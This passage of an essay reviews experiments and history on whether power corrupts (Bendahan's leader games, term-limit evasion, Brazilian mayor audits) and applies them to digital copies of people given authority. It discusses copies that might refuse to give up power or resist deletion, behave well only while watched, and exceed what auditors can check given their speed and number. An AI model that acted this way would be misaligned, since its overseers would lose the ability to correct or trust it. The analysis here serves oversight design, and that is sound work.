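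The experiment didn't measure discomfort, and simpler explanations may account for the results. A fourth option offers three times as much extra money, $8.40 instead of $2.80, which might tempt someone whose conscience hasn't changed. With three followers, the same gain takes 20 points from each follower instead of 60, so leaders can tell themselves that nobody loses much. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this second explanation and compare it to politicians robbing the treasury, where each taxpayer loses very little but the total is enormous.

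For a copy, it makes little practical difference whether power dulled the leaders' consciences or just gave them better opportunities. A copy that handles the fares of a million passengers can take a cent from each and collect $10,000. No passenger would miss the cent, and the leaders took more in the same kind of situation.

### Breaking a rule you have just endorsed

In a second study, the same researchers tested whether people would break rules they believed in. They first asked 270 students what a responsible leader should do in the game. About 81% chose the default, 16% the prosocial option and 3% the antisocial one. They told everyone the results and then appointed leaders. The analysis covers 240 students, of whom 168 led.

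Each leader made 15 decisions in three stages of five, with 100 points now worth $2. In the first stage, every leader had one follower. The default gave the leader 100 points and the follower 70, the prosocial option gave both 90, and the antisocial option gave the leader 150 and the follower 10. For 96 of the leaders, nothing changed in the later stages. The other 72, chosen at random, got two more followers in the second stage. In the third, they also got a very antisocial option that gave them 250 points and each follower 10.

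Among leaders who had not recommended the antisocial option beforehand, 44 of the 94 with little power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 13 of the 67 with more power. By those figures, about 81% of the more powerful leaders and 53% of the others broke a rule they had endorsed the same day. The probability that a powerful leader would choose an antisocial option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third. For leaders whose power stayed the same, it was 14%, 13% and 15%.

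The extra followers made less difference here than in the first study, and the change from the first stage to the second fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Most of the increase came with the very antisocial option, which fits the idea that better opportunities caused much of it.

The 53% matters as much as the 81%, because those leaders had power over only one stranger and could gain only about ten more dollars over ten rounds. More than half of them still took money in a way they had said a responsible leader wouldn't. Being able to decide unobserved, with nobody to answer to, seems to have been enough to make them do it. But taking points that a researcher provided is very different from embezzling. People may have seen the experiment as just a game, and some who took the money might never steal from a colleague.

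### Honest people took less, but power moved them just as much

Several weeks before the game, the students had filled in a personality questionnaire that includes a measure of honesty. They had also taken an intelligence test and given saliva samples. Just before the game, each played a sequential prisoner's dilemma for money. One player can send 10 points to another, which the experimenters triple. The second player then has 40 points and can split them evenly or keep them all. Bendahan and colleagues classified students who would keep them all as selfish.

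At first, honest leaders made fewer antisocial choices (a standardized effect of −0.33, where 0 would mean no relation), and selfish leaders made more (0.26). But neither honesty nor selfishness predicted how much a leader's choices worsened. The effect of power on that change was 0.54 in a simple model and 0.30 in a model that included all the other measurements, and it was about as large for honest leaders as for dishonest ones.

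The researchers write that honesty did not "shield" leaders from corruption, meaning that honest leaders who gained power got worse by about as much as dishonest ones did. But honest leaders made fewer antisocial choices to begin with, and they still tended to make fewer in the last stage. The correlation between honesty and antisocial choices across all the leaders was −0.22 in that stage, compared with −0.30 in the first. Somebody who picked an honest person to copy would have gained something, though less than the person's ordinary behavior would have suggested. The study also had too few people to rule out a modest protective effect.

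Testosterone was the only thing that changed how leaders responded to power. The effect of power on later antisocial choices was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone (1.91 versus 0.81). Bendahan and colleagues point out that testosterone, like power, seems to make people more sensitive to rewards and less sensitive to punishment and to other people's feelings. But the men in the study had over five times as much testosterone as the women, so it is hard, even with careful statistics, to separate the hormone's effect from other differences between men and women. The finding comes from 168 people and needs to be replicated. Leaders who behaved worse as the game went on also tended to be younger, more outgoing and more conscientious, but the researchers decline to interpret these patterns because they had not predicted them.

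### The kind of person who wants to be in charge

Other experiments support the idea that power attracts corruptible people. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) ran five studies with 1,366 people. They measured dominance, the tendency to be forceful and get one's own way, by asking how much people agreed with statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way".

In the first study, 204 students threw a die twice where nobody could see it and reported the total, earning a raffle ticket for each point. No one could tell whether a particular student had lied, but more dominant students reported higher totals, which suggests that they lied more. In the second, 179 employed adults threw a virtual die five times and needed a total of at least 14 to qualify for a well-paid extra task. The researchers had fixed the total at 12, so the 63 people who claimed 14 or more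 were lying. People with senior or supervisory jobs lied more often, and they were also more dominant. Once Kim and Guinote took dominance into account, the link between power and lying was no longer statistically significant. They found the same pattern in a survey of 664 people during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which bosses broke more lockdown rules than other employees did.

Dominance explains part of why powerful people cheated more in these studies, but most of the difference remains unexplained. When the researchers took dominance into account, the effect of power fell from 0.360 to 0.299 (17%) in the study with the fixed die, and from 0.121 to 0.103 (15%) in the pandemic survey. Neither effect was still statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that powerful people cheat more because dominant people end up at the top, not because of power itself. Drops this small don't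 support so strong a conclusion.

Kim and Guinote have stronger evidence from the two studies in which they assigned power at random. In one, students played either managers of an imaginary art gallery or their assistants. Managers chose their assistant's task and the size of the assistant's voucher. Afterwards, the managers were slightly less willing than the assistants to excuse cheating. In the other study, 178 working adults wrote about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then reported how many of six puzzles they had solved. Only three could be solved. People who wrote about having power were about as likely as the others to claim they had solved more than three.

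Power did not make the gallery managers cheat, but it did make the Swiss students take more. Part of the reason may be that the Swiss leaders' power let them take larger amounts, while the gallery managers had a job with duties attached. Kim and Guinote suggest that the managers' status may have made them feel responsible. If so, it might be better to give copies of people a clearly defined job than general permission to get things done. But the comparison is rough, because the gallery study measured what students thought of cheating rather than whether they cheated. The researchers chose this measure because a trial run had shown that students rarely lied on university premises.

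Dominance was linked to dishonesty more consistently than power was, and the link appeared in all five studies. It was never strong, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.26, so dominance accounts for about 2% to 7% of the differences between people in dishonesty. The link weakened in the puzzle study when Kim and Guinote controlled for how much people wanted to do well. Measuring dominance might help an employer avoid some bad choices, but on this evidence it would be a poor way to identify the particular person who will cheat.

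### Generosity depends on who is looking

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 effects from 48 papers and 14,871 people. All the studies briefly made people feel powerful or powerless, then measured whether they helped, donated, shared or cooperated. On average, power made no significant difference.

That average combines large differences in both directions. Powerful people were clearly more generous than powerless ones when others could see the behavior (0.75 standard deviations), and less generous when no one could (−0.37, just short of statistical significance). For 83 of the 106 effects, the studies didn't specify whether anyone could see. Powerful people also helped more when the request mentioned what they would gain from helping (0.72), but not when it appealed to their concern for others.

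The evidence that powerful people are generous in public looks fairly sound, but the evidence that they are stingy in private is weaker. Two of the ten effects for public behavior may count the same experiments twice, since an unpublished manuscript and a journal article report the same numbers of participants, but the average stays strongly positive without them. In Zhu and colleagues' appendix of individual effects, five of the thirteen for private behavior have a sign that contradicts their own confidence interval. One is listed as −0.86 with an interval from 0.40 to 1.32. If the intervals are right and the signs are wrong, the simple average of the thirteen moves from about −0.4 to about +0.1.

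If people test a copy by giving it some authority, and it knows they are watching, it may look better than it would have without the authority. A copy of a vain person would have the strongest reason to be generous in front of an audience.

The overall result doesn't refute Acton, because a person can give to charity as much as ever and still pad an expense account. Bendahan and colleagues measured whether leaders took from people who couldn't stop them, which is closer to corruption than failing to donate is. But if power reliably made people care less about others, the average across 106 attempts would probably show some sign of it, and it doesn't.

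### How far to trust these experiments

#### Remembering power and having it

Researchers usually make people feel powerful by asking them to recall an occasion when they were in charge. This is cheap and can work on anyone, but participants may guess what the researcher hopes to see and act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Remembering power also isn't the same as having it. Bendahan and colleagues make both criticisms, and they avoided asking their leaders how powerful they felt so as not to reveal what they were studying. They instead asked 90 other students, who agreed that a leader with more followers and options would feel more powerful. Publishing the poll on responsible leadership also encouraged the leaders to behave well, so any demand effect would have improved their behavior.

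Recalled power and assigned power haven't clearly produced different results, at least for generosity. Zhu and colleagues found an average effect of −0.03 in 66 cases where researchers evoked an experience of power and −0.10 in 29 cases where they gave people some actual control, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is only weak support for the recall method, because neither approach had much effect.

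#### Results that did not come back

Power posing is the best-known failure to replicate in this field. In 2010, researchers reported that people who briefly held an expansive posture felt more powerful, took more risks, and had more testosterone and less of the stress hormone cortisol. A talk about it drew 25 million views on the TED website. A later team repeated the experiment with many more people. Posing again made people feel more powerful, but the team found no effect on their behavior or hormones.

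*Power Posing* (Joseph Simmons and Uri Simonsohn, 2015) calculates that the new data ruled out any effect on risk-taking larger than 0.06 standard deviations. With 21 people in each group, the original study would have had only a 5.6% chance of detecting an effect that small. Simmons and Simonsohn also examined 33 studies that the original researchers had cited in their defense. Studies of a real effect tend to produce many very small p-values, but when there's no effect, the significant p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. The 33 studies looked like the second case. They suggest a harmless reason, that laboratories write up the studies that work and forget the rest.

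The failed replication doesn't show that the other findings are false. Power posing is an unusual way to give someone power, whereas Bendahan and colleagues gave their leaders real control over real money. But the failed replication does raise a problem for the theory that power changes behavior mainly by changing feelings, because its participants felt more powerful and behaved no differently. Eight years later, *On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023) still listed the hormonal changes from power posing among the established effects of power.

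If researchers publish only the experiments that worked, the average of the published results will be too high, however many studies are pooled. Zhu and colleagues partly addressed this by including 36 effects from unpublished work, which didn't differ significantly from the published ones.

#### The Stanford prison experiment

The most famous experiment on power is also one of the weakest. In 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison at Stanford University and randomly assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners. He planned to run the study for two weeks but stopped it after six days because some of the guards had become so cruel. For decades, textbooks presented it as proof that ordinary people become tyrants when given power.

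Thibault Le Texier examined the experiment's archives and interviewed 15 participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the guards had received precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners. Nobody had told them that they were subjects too, so they could reasonably think they were helping the staff run the study. Zimbardo had also borrowed much of the design from a prison exercise that some of his students had staged three months earlier, and his team's records were incomplete and one-sided. According to Le Texier, the participants almost never forgot they were in an experiment.

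With a demand effect this large, the experiment shows almost nothing about what power does on its own. It may show something about how people act when an authority they respect asks them to be harsh and tells them it serves a good cause. That matters for copies too, since they will mostly work for somebody. But if a copy mistreats people because its operators told it to, the problem lies as much with the operators as with the person they copied.

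### What no laboratory has tried

Ethics committees and budgets keep researchers from giving anyone much power for long. In Bendahan and colleagues' study, the most powerful leaders held their extra power for ten decisions. An official who makes 20 decisions a day, 250 days a year, makes 20,000 in a four-year term. People in the study behaved worse over an hour or so as their options grew, but it didn't test what happens after that. A leader who takes more on the tenth decision than on the first might keep getting worse, settle down, or become ashamed.

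We also don't know what happens when there is a lot to gain. The Swiss leaders could make between $1 and $8.40 extra each time they took from their followers, and the people in the puzzle study could earn at most 50 pence. Kim and Guinote say that their stakes were low. Some people who would take $3 would never take $3 million, because they could no longer tell themselves that it didn't matter. Others aren't tempted by $3 but would be by a larger sum, and experiments with small stakes can't identify them.

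Every participant also answered to the experimenters, who wrote the rules, held the money and could end the session. Leaders didn't have to fear retaliation from their followers, but they couldn't change the rules, recruit supporters or dismiss the experimenters. Bendahan and colleagues recommend that later games include some chance of getting caught. Nobody has suggested how to run a game that the players could take over.

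Holding power for a long time also exposes people to things that a short game cannot, including flattery. Tobore argues that powerful people come to feel superior partly because subordinates praise them too much and rarely disagree, so that jokes they once laughed at begin to sound like insults. This plausibly happens in many offices, but his review supports the idea mostly with argument, and no one has tested it by exposing volunteers to years of flattery. The nearest thing to such a test is the record of people who held office.

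### Would a copy be affected in the same way?

If power would make Victor take money from the bus company, it would make a faithful copy of him do so too, whether the copy is a brain emulation or a learned imitator. The two kinds of copy differ in what happens when they aren't fully faithful.

An emulation would have to reproduce whatever in Victor responds to power. If Sabey's team is right that power changes behavior mainly through feelings, an emulation that got his reasoning right and his emotions wrong might respond to a promotion less than he would, or in some way that he never would. Leaving out hormones, which Eon Systems' simulated fly largely lacks, could also change the response. An emulation without testosterone would not fully reproduce Victor, though if the Swiss result holds up, it might be somewhat safer than he is. Lowering the hormone on purpose probably wouldn't remove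 the risk, because power also made leaders with low testosterone behave worse, though by less.

A learned imitator has no hormones and may have nothing like Victor's feelings, but it needs only to predict what he does. If its training data show Victor both with and without power over people, it can learn the difference. An imitator trained only on the first stage of the Swiss game, before the leaders gained any extra power, would have learned that they took money in all five rounds 20% of the time. If it had behaved the same way in the last stage, it would have been much more honest than the real leaders, who took money in all five rounds 39% of the time. Similarly, an imitator trained on Victor's behavior only as a deputy might behave better as director than he would.

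An imitator could also make the opposite mistake and give Victor the vices of a fictional despot. Imitators that start from a language model fill the gaps in a person's record with what they have learned about people in general, as the tests of digital twins found. Writing about power includes many tyrants and the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely. The operators could not check for this mistake by comparing the imitator with Victor, because he has never run anything without a boss.

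## What rulers and officials did with concentrated power

The most powerful leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' game had their extra power for ten decisions, while Porfirio Díaz was president of Mexico for about thirty years. Díaz wasn't randomly assigned the job, so we can't use his career to separate the effects of power from the character of a man who wanted it. But rulers had high stakes and long periods in office, which experimenters can't offer. They could also choose whether to give up their power, a choice no experiment has included.

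Whether a copy gives up its authority matters a lot. If it misuses that authority for a year and then gives it up, people can repair much of the damage. If it won't, they have to live with its later mistakes too.

### What counts as giving up power

Relinquishing power means giving it up when you know you could probably have kept it. Suppose that Victor, the ambitious deputy director, becomes mayor. He relinquishes power only if he could have stayed in office, leaves anyway, and doesn't control his successor. He hasn't relinquished it if the voters throw him out, or if he leaves after two terms because the courts would enforce the city charter's limit. He also hasn't relinquished it if he gets a loyal assistant elected and goes on making the decisions.

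Real cases often mix outside restraint with voluntarily giving up power. A mayor who obeys a charter he could easily rewrite is hardly restrained by it, so his obedience comes close to giving up power. To judge a case, we need to know what power the ruler could have kept, who could have stopped him, and what he expected to happen to him afterwards. Some rulers leave because they expect a pleasant life afterwards, while others cling to power because they expect to be shot if they lose it.

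### Sulla

The Roman general Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war in 82 BC after marching on Rome for the second time. Romans traditionally appointed a dictator for at most six months, but Sulla's appointment had no end date. It approved everything he had already done and let him put citizens to death without trial. He posted lists of his enemies, and anyone who killed a man on the lists could collect a reward, while the state took the victim's property. Ancient writers put the dead in the thousands, and modern historians still argue about the number.

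Sulla then rewrote Rome's laws to strengthen the Senate, and resigned. Historians disagree about whether he resigned in 81, 80 or 79 BC. According to the Greek historian Appian, he dismissed his bodyguard and offered to account for his actions to anyone who asked. Appian also writes that when a boy followed him home shouting abuse, Sulla said the boy would stop anyone who held such power in future from giving it up.

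Sulla could have kept the dictatorship for life. Hardly anyone in Rome could have stopped him, since his leading opponents there were dead or in exile. He also had good reason to feel safe as a private citizen. He had given land in Italy to tens of thousands of his veterans and freed about 10,000 slaves of the men he had killed, and both groups would lose if his enemies came back. He retired to the coast near Naples, wrote his memoirs and died in 78 BC.

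By the definition above, Sulla's resignation is one of the clearest cases of relinquishing power on record, yet he was a mass murderer. A person who would give power back could therefore still be a terrible choice to copy. Sulla seems to have wanted power to defeat his enemies and rebuild the state as he thought it should be, and he stopped when he had done both. These limited goals made him willing to leave, but they didn't restrain how he pursued them.

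Sulla was cheerful and easily moved to pity when he was young. His biographer Plutarch wondered whether power had changed him or only revealed a cruelty that was already there, but left the question for another book.

### Washington

George Washington gave up power twice, the first time in 1783. He commanded an army that had just won a war and that Congress had not paid properly for years. A colonel had suggested in 1782 that he become king, and he had angrily refused. When officers at the army's camp in Newburgh, New York, talked of defying Congress, he persuaded them not to. In December 1783 he returned his commission to Congress and went home to Virginia.

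It isn't clear how much power Washington could have kept if he had tried. Congress had no other army to use against him, but most of his soldiers had already gone home, and thirteen states with their own militias would have had to accept his rule. He may have been the only person with a chance of becoming a dictator, and even he might have failed.

Washington's decision to leave the presidency is a clearer case. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley et al., 2020) notes that Thomas Jefferson thought the lack of term limits was one of the biggest defects of the US Constitution. Every elector had voted for Washington both times, so he could very probably have won a third term. He left in 1797 anyway, and no president won a third term until 1940. But leaving was a small sacrifice. He was 65 and tired of attacks in the newspapers, and he had hoped to retire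 four years earlier. He was going home to a large estate as the most admired man in the country.

Washington still held power over enslaved people, more than 300 of whom lived at Mount Vernon when he died. While he was president in Philadelphia, a Pennsylvania law let enslaved people claim their freedom if an owner from another state kept them there for more than six months, so he sent the people he enslaved out of the state before the time was up. When a young woman, Ona Judge, escaped from his household in 1796, he tried more than once to get her back. His will freed the people he owned, but only after his wife's death.

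Washington's conduct as president didn't predict how he would use power over people who had no vote and no legal protection. The public watched him as president, and his reputation depended on how he governed. At Mount Vernon, the law favored him and his income depended on keeping people enslaved. An employer choosing someone to copy for a job with a new kind of power should look for evidence of how that person has used that kind of power, or something close to it.

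### Díaz

Díaz, a Mexican general, rebelled against two presidents on the ground that they were seeking re-election. His revolt in 1871 failed, but a second in 1876 made him president. An amendment in 1878 barred presidents from serving two terms in a row. Díaz obeyed it and handed the presidency to his friend Manuel González in 1880.

Díaz returned to the presidency in 1884. An amendment in 1887 allowed a president one consecutive re-election, and another in 1890 removed the limit altogether. By then he had great influence over the governors, the courts and Congress. The people who could have stopped him were mainly regional strongmen, and he bought them off or used the army against them. In 1908 he told an American journalist that Mexico was ready for democracy and that he would not run again. Two years later, at 79, he ran again and had his opponent, Francisco Madero, arrested. Madero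 had campaigned on Díaz's old promise of no re-election. A revolution followed, Díaz resigned in May 1911, and he died in exile in Paris.

By 1881, Díaz had taken power by force, promised not to stay, and kept his promise. But he had left under a rule he had proposed himself, a friend was in charge, and he was free to return. In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey limits that require only a temporary exit, because they can hope to return. Díaz fits this well, and his clean record would have misled anyone who chose to copy him in 1881.

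### Rawlings

In June 1979, soldiers in Ghana freed Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer on trial for mutiny, and he became head of a military government. It executed eight senior officers, including three former heads of state. Less than four months later, it handed power to an elected president, Hilla Limann. Rawlings overthrew Limann at the end of 1981 and ruled without elections until 1992. He then won two elections under a new constitution that limited presidents to two terms. In January 2001 he left office and was succeeded by the opposition candidate, who had defeated his vice president.

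According to Versteeg and colleagues, Rawlings admitted that he had wanted to stay and hadn't tried because he knew it would never succeed, though from the outside his departure looks as honorable as Washington's. Parliament could remove the two-term limit only through a referendum with at least 40% turnout and 75% approval. Leaving was also fairly safe for him, since the constitution protected members of his military government from prosecution for what they had done in office. He lived in Ghana until he died in 2020.

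Rawlings left office under a term limit, but he might have stayed if he had been able to win the referendum or if the limit had been easier to remove. We know his reason for leaving only because he stated it. When someone obeys a limit, we often can't tell whether they accept it or just expect that breaking it would fail.

### How often presidents try to stay

Versteeg and colleagues counted 234 occasions, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term ran out between 2000 and August 2018. In 60 cases, somebody made a serious attempt to get around the limit, and 40 of these attempts succeeded. Six were meant to benefit a past or future president instead of the one in office.

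| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Ask the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor and control him | 6 | 2 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

The paper says about a third of presidents tried to stay in office, but its count of 60 out of 234 is 26%. It puts the share at about half when the strongest democracies are left out. The cases are expired terms, not people, so Álvaro Uribe of Colombia counts twice, because he won an extra term in 2006 and failed to get another in 2010.

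These figures set a floor under the number of presidents who wanted to stay, because people like Rawlings count among those who didn't try. A president makes an attempt only if he wants to stay and thinks he has a reasonable chance. If 90% of presidents wanted to stay and 29% of those saw a chance, the share who tried would be:

0.90 × 0.29 ≈ 26%

The result would be the same if only 26% wanted to stay and all of them saw a chance. Counting attempts can't show whether the share who wanted to stay is closer to 26% or 90%, and that difference matters a great deal for predicting what a copy would do in a position where nobody could stop it.

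None of the 60 attempts ignored the constitution outright. Presidents changed it, replaced it or had judges reinterpret it, and 46 of the attempts were by leaders who first came to power in democratic elections. A copy that would never break a rule might still be dangerous if it had the power to change the rules. Its operators should ask whether it accepts the purpose of a limit, which is harder to test than whether it obeys the wording.

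Colombia's Constitutional Court, which blocked Uribe in 2010, was the only court in the data to stop an attempt, while courts played some part in 30% of the successful ones. When attempts to amend the constitution failed, the reason was usually popular resistance, as in Burkina Faso and Paraguay, where protesters burned their parliaments' chambers. Rulers need many people to put up with them, and whether copies would need that too depends partly on their speed and number.

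Leaders who tried to rule through a successor failed in four of six cases. The main exception is Vladimir Putin, who kept control of Russia while Dmitry Medvedev was president. A leader who could install a faithful copy of himself would know the successor's mind unusually well, but the copy might want the job for itself.

### What dictators can expect after leaving

The presidents in that survey all had a set date for leaving office. Many dictators have no such date, and some have good reason to fear leaving. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) collected data on the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime as the group that a country's leaders come from, so it can outlast any one leader. They used another dataset on leaders' fates to examine what happened to whoever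 was in charge when a regime collapsed.

| Fate of the last leader | New autocracy followed | Democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 14% | 6% |
| Jailed | 22% | 11% |
| Exiled | 38% | 23% |
| None of these | 27% | 60% |

The danger to dictators also depends on how they ruled. In personalist regimes, where one person controls policy and appointments, 69% of leaders faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% in regimes run by a dominant party. Force ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes and over 60% of the party ones, while military governments more often left power through negotiation.

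Geddes and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A party or a professional army can survive a change of regime and enforce promises made to the old leader. A dictator who has taken all the power has left no organization strong enough to protect him, so he has less reason to trust an offer of safety and more reason to fight. Someone who did not at first intend to stay forever could end up in this position by weakening everyone who might check him.

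We can't tell from the data how many dictators would have left if they had felt safe. The categories for how a regime ended include coups, uprisings, invasions, lost elections and rule changes by insiders, but there is no separate one for a leader who resigned when he could have stayed, so someone like Sulla would be hard to find.

What happens to a copy after it gives up power depends largely on its operators. If they delete copies they no longer need, a copy that minds being deleted may see stepping down much as a personalist dictator sees losing power. A credible promise that it will keep running, with something worthwhile to do, would put it closer to Rawlings's position. The promise has to come from someone who can still keep it after the copy has given up its power.

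### Mayors who could be re-elected and mayors who couldn't

Most abuses of power are much smaller than refusing to leave office. Brazil has unusually good evidence about the smaller abuses because in 2003 its federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. About 10 to 15 auditors spent about a week in each municipality, going through the accounts and checking whether the goods and buildings listed in them existed.

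In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the audit reports on 476 municipalities to count money lost to rigged contracts, inflated invoices and outright theft. In the town of Itapetinga, for example, the authorities announced each contract for school lunches an hour before bids closed, and the only company that ever bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother. Auditors found at least one case of corruption in 79% of the municipalities.

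Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row. Under first-term mayors, who could still run for re-election, 5.5% of the audited money was lost to corruption, compared with 7.4% under second-term mayors. After adjusting for other differences between the towns, Ferraz and Finan estimate that first-term mayors stole 27% less.

The lottery decided which towns to audit but not which mayors were in their second term, so the difference could have other causes. Winning twice might take cunning that also helps with stealing. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and the difference remained. The results were similar when they compared towns where the mayor had narrowly won re-election with towns where a newcomer had narrowly beaten the mayor. Mayors might also learn to steal over time. Ferraz and Finan can't rule this out,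 but the difference held up among mayors with equal political experience, and it was small in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, which learning alone wouldn't explain.

Their explanation is that some dishonest mayors behave well for as long as they want another term. Let r be what a dishonest mayor could steal now, μ what he expects to be able to steal next term, E the pleasure of being mayor, and δ how much he values next term compared with this one. He behaves honestly in his first term if:

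r ≤ δ · (μ + E)

Say an official could steal $30,000 now, expects to steal $40,000 next term, and values the office itself at $10,000. If δ is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000, so he steals nothing for four years and then starts.

This makes a clean first term less informative than it looks. If π is the share of mayors who are honest and λ is the share of dishonest ones who behave well until re-election, the chance that a mayor with a clean first term is honest is:

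π / (π + (1 − π) · λ)

If half of mayors are honest and 80% of the others wait to misbehave, the probability that a mayor is honest after four years of good behavior is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%, up from 50%. The same arithmetic applies to anyone whose good record comes from a job in which they would have lost something they wanted by behaving badly.

Mayors who could run again still lost about three-quarters as much money to corruption as those who couldn't, so re-election was a fairly weak restraint on average. Audits also seem to reduce corruption. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, a later analysis of the Brazilian program, estimates that they reduced it by R$567,135 a year per municipality, including the effect on other towns. Audits would not have this effect on a copy that could alter its own accounts.

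### Rulers who got the job by birth

Presidents, generals and mayors had to compete for power, but European monarchs mostly inherited it, so their record includes people who might never have sought it. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studies 339 reigns in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. It starts from grades that the biologist Frederick Adams Woods published in 1913 for each monarch's intelligence and for the state's fortunes during the reign. Woods rated 123 of the monarchs as clearly capable, 128 as clearly incapable and the rest as neither.

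Woods might have judged a king clever because his kingdom was doing well. To avoid this problem, Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this could harm their children, so some heirs were less able for reasons unconnected with the state of the country. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, was about as inbred as a child of siblings and couldn't talk until he was four. Spain declined under him and flourished under Carlos III, who was much less inbred and a capable king.

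Across all the reigns, an increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability led to a 16% larger territory and a 14% larger urban population. But ability made almost no difference where a parliament or other institution could check the monarch.

That result is relevant to copying, but only by analogy. Woods deliberately left moral qualities out of the grades, so this is evidence only about how clever rulers were. If character works in the same way, the choice of whom to copy would matter most where nobody could overrule the copy. A ruler's ability also wasn't good for everyone. Part of what it brought was more territory, and neighbors who lost cities to an able king might not want him copied.

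Heirs were also not a random sample of humanity. They came from families that had fought for their thrones, and they grew up expecting to rule. A few gave up their crowns, including Emperor Charles V, who retired to a monastery in Spain in the 1550s, and Queen Christina of Sweden, who abdicated in 1654. Most kept the throne until they died, but this is weak evidence of greed for power, because their subjects generally thought a king had a duty to stay.

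### The people missing from the record

If most rulers wanted power before they had it, their behavior may be a poor guide to how everybody else would behave. Suppose that 100 people out of every 10,000 badly want to rule, and 10 of them succeed. Of the other 9,900, three end up in charge by accident. Suppose also that 80% of the people who wanted power would refuse to give it up, compared with 20% of everyone else. Among the 13 rulers, the share who refuse to leave is:

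(10 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2) / 13 ≈ 66%

In the whole population, it is:

(100 × 0.8 + 9,900 × 0.2) / 10,000 ≈ 21%

In this example, about one in five people can't be trusted with power, but a historian who studied only rulers would conclude that two in three can't. The historian would also have only three rulers to learn from about the other 99% of humanity.

A sample of rulers in power at a given moment also overrepresents those who stayed for a long time. If half of all rulers leave after 4 years and the other half stay for 28, the second half account for 28 / (28 + 4) = 88% of all the years of rule. People who turned power down don't appear in the sample at all.

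Selection can also make rulers better than average. Parties and voters reject some candidates for being dishonest or cruel, and the presidents of stable democracies had to win the support of both. But this weeds out people with bad reputations more effectively than people with bad intentions, as the case of the Brazilian mayors suggests.

Ancient Athens chose ordinary people by lot for most of its public offices, usually for a single year, and each official had to account for his conduct at the end. The system lasted for most of two centuries. But the Athenians mostly drew their officials from volunteers and gave each one little power. They elected their generals, who needed special skill and commanded armies. Athens shows that people who would never have fought their way to the top can do a public job under close supervision, but it doesn't show what they would do without that supervision.

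### How much of this applies to a copy

A copy's operators can give it power it never sought, so how well the record of rulers applies depends on whom they copy. Díaz and the presidents who rewrote their constitutions are fair comparisons for a copy of Victor, but much less relevant to a copy of his unambitious colleague Irene. There is hardly any evidence about how people like her act with unchecked power, and that lack of evidence doesn't show that she would be safe.

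The findings about restraints on power apply better to copies than the findings about character do. Brazilian mayors behave differently when they face another election, and Rawlings gave up because he expected to fail. We can use both findings without knowing what kind of person was in charge. But a copy may work where there are no elections, the auditors can't keep up and failure is unlikely. Then, as with the manager whose copy often worked unobserved, the original's record will make the copy look safer than it is.

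Washington in 1775 is perhaps the closest historical match for someone chosen for a powerful position partly because of his character. Congress appointed him to command the army, he said he wasn't equal to the job, and eight years later he resigned his command. Even he may have been less reluctant than he sounded, because he had been attending Congress in his military uniform.

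## What speed and large numbers of copies change

The rulers and officials in the historical record all worked at ordinary human speed, and there was only one of each. Suppose the city copies Irene, Victor's unambitious colleague, instead of Victor. It runs 1,000 copies of her, each living 100 days per calendar day, to approve contracts, hire staff and settle complaints. Irene is honest and the copies are perfect, but they will work without much of what surrounds an honest official.

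A restraint is anything other than a person's own values that keeps them from abusing power. The table lists six restraints that apply to almost anyone in office and shows how each changes when the office-holder is a fast copy or one of many copies.

| Restraint | Higher speed | More copies |
|---|---|---|
| Observers who can keep up | Weaker | Weaker |
| Punishment | Weaker if it comes slowly | Weaker if copies care more about the group than about themselves |
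| Dependence on followers | Slightly weaker | Much weaker if copies do the followers' jobs |
| Rivals | Weaker unless the rivals are as fast | Weaker if copies hold the rival posts |
| Fatigue | No change | Weaker, because a rested copy can take over |
| Death | No change | No change |

Auditors in Brazil spent about a week in each municipality. In that week, one of Irene's copies would live 700 days, or almost two years. If each copy makes one decision per subjective day that it could abuse, the 1,000 copies make 100,000 such decisions every calendar day. An auditor who checks 20 a day could easily cover Irene herself, but the city would need 5,000 auditors to check everything her copies do. With 50 auditors, it could check 1%. A copy that would gain G from an abuse, and lose P if an auditor found it, comes out ahead if:

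0.99 × G > 0.01 × P

So the penalty has to be at least 99 times the gain to deter it. The city could instead slow the copies down, delay their decisions until somebody has checked them, or run auditors as fast as the copies. Slowing the copies or delaying their decisions gives up some of the benefit of having copies. Auditors that fast would have to be software too, and the city would need a reason to trust them.

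Heavy penalties may not deter copies well either. For a copy running at 100 times human speed, a trial that takes a year is 100 subjective years away. If the copy discounts future penalties by 5% per subjective year, it would give this one only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of its full weight. The operators could punish the copy much sooner by switching it off, but someone would have to notice the abuse first.

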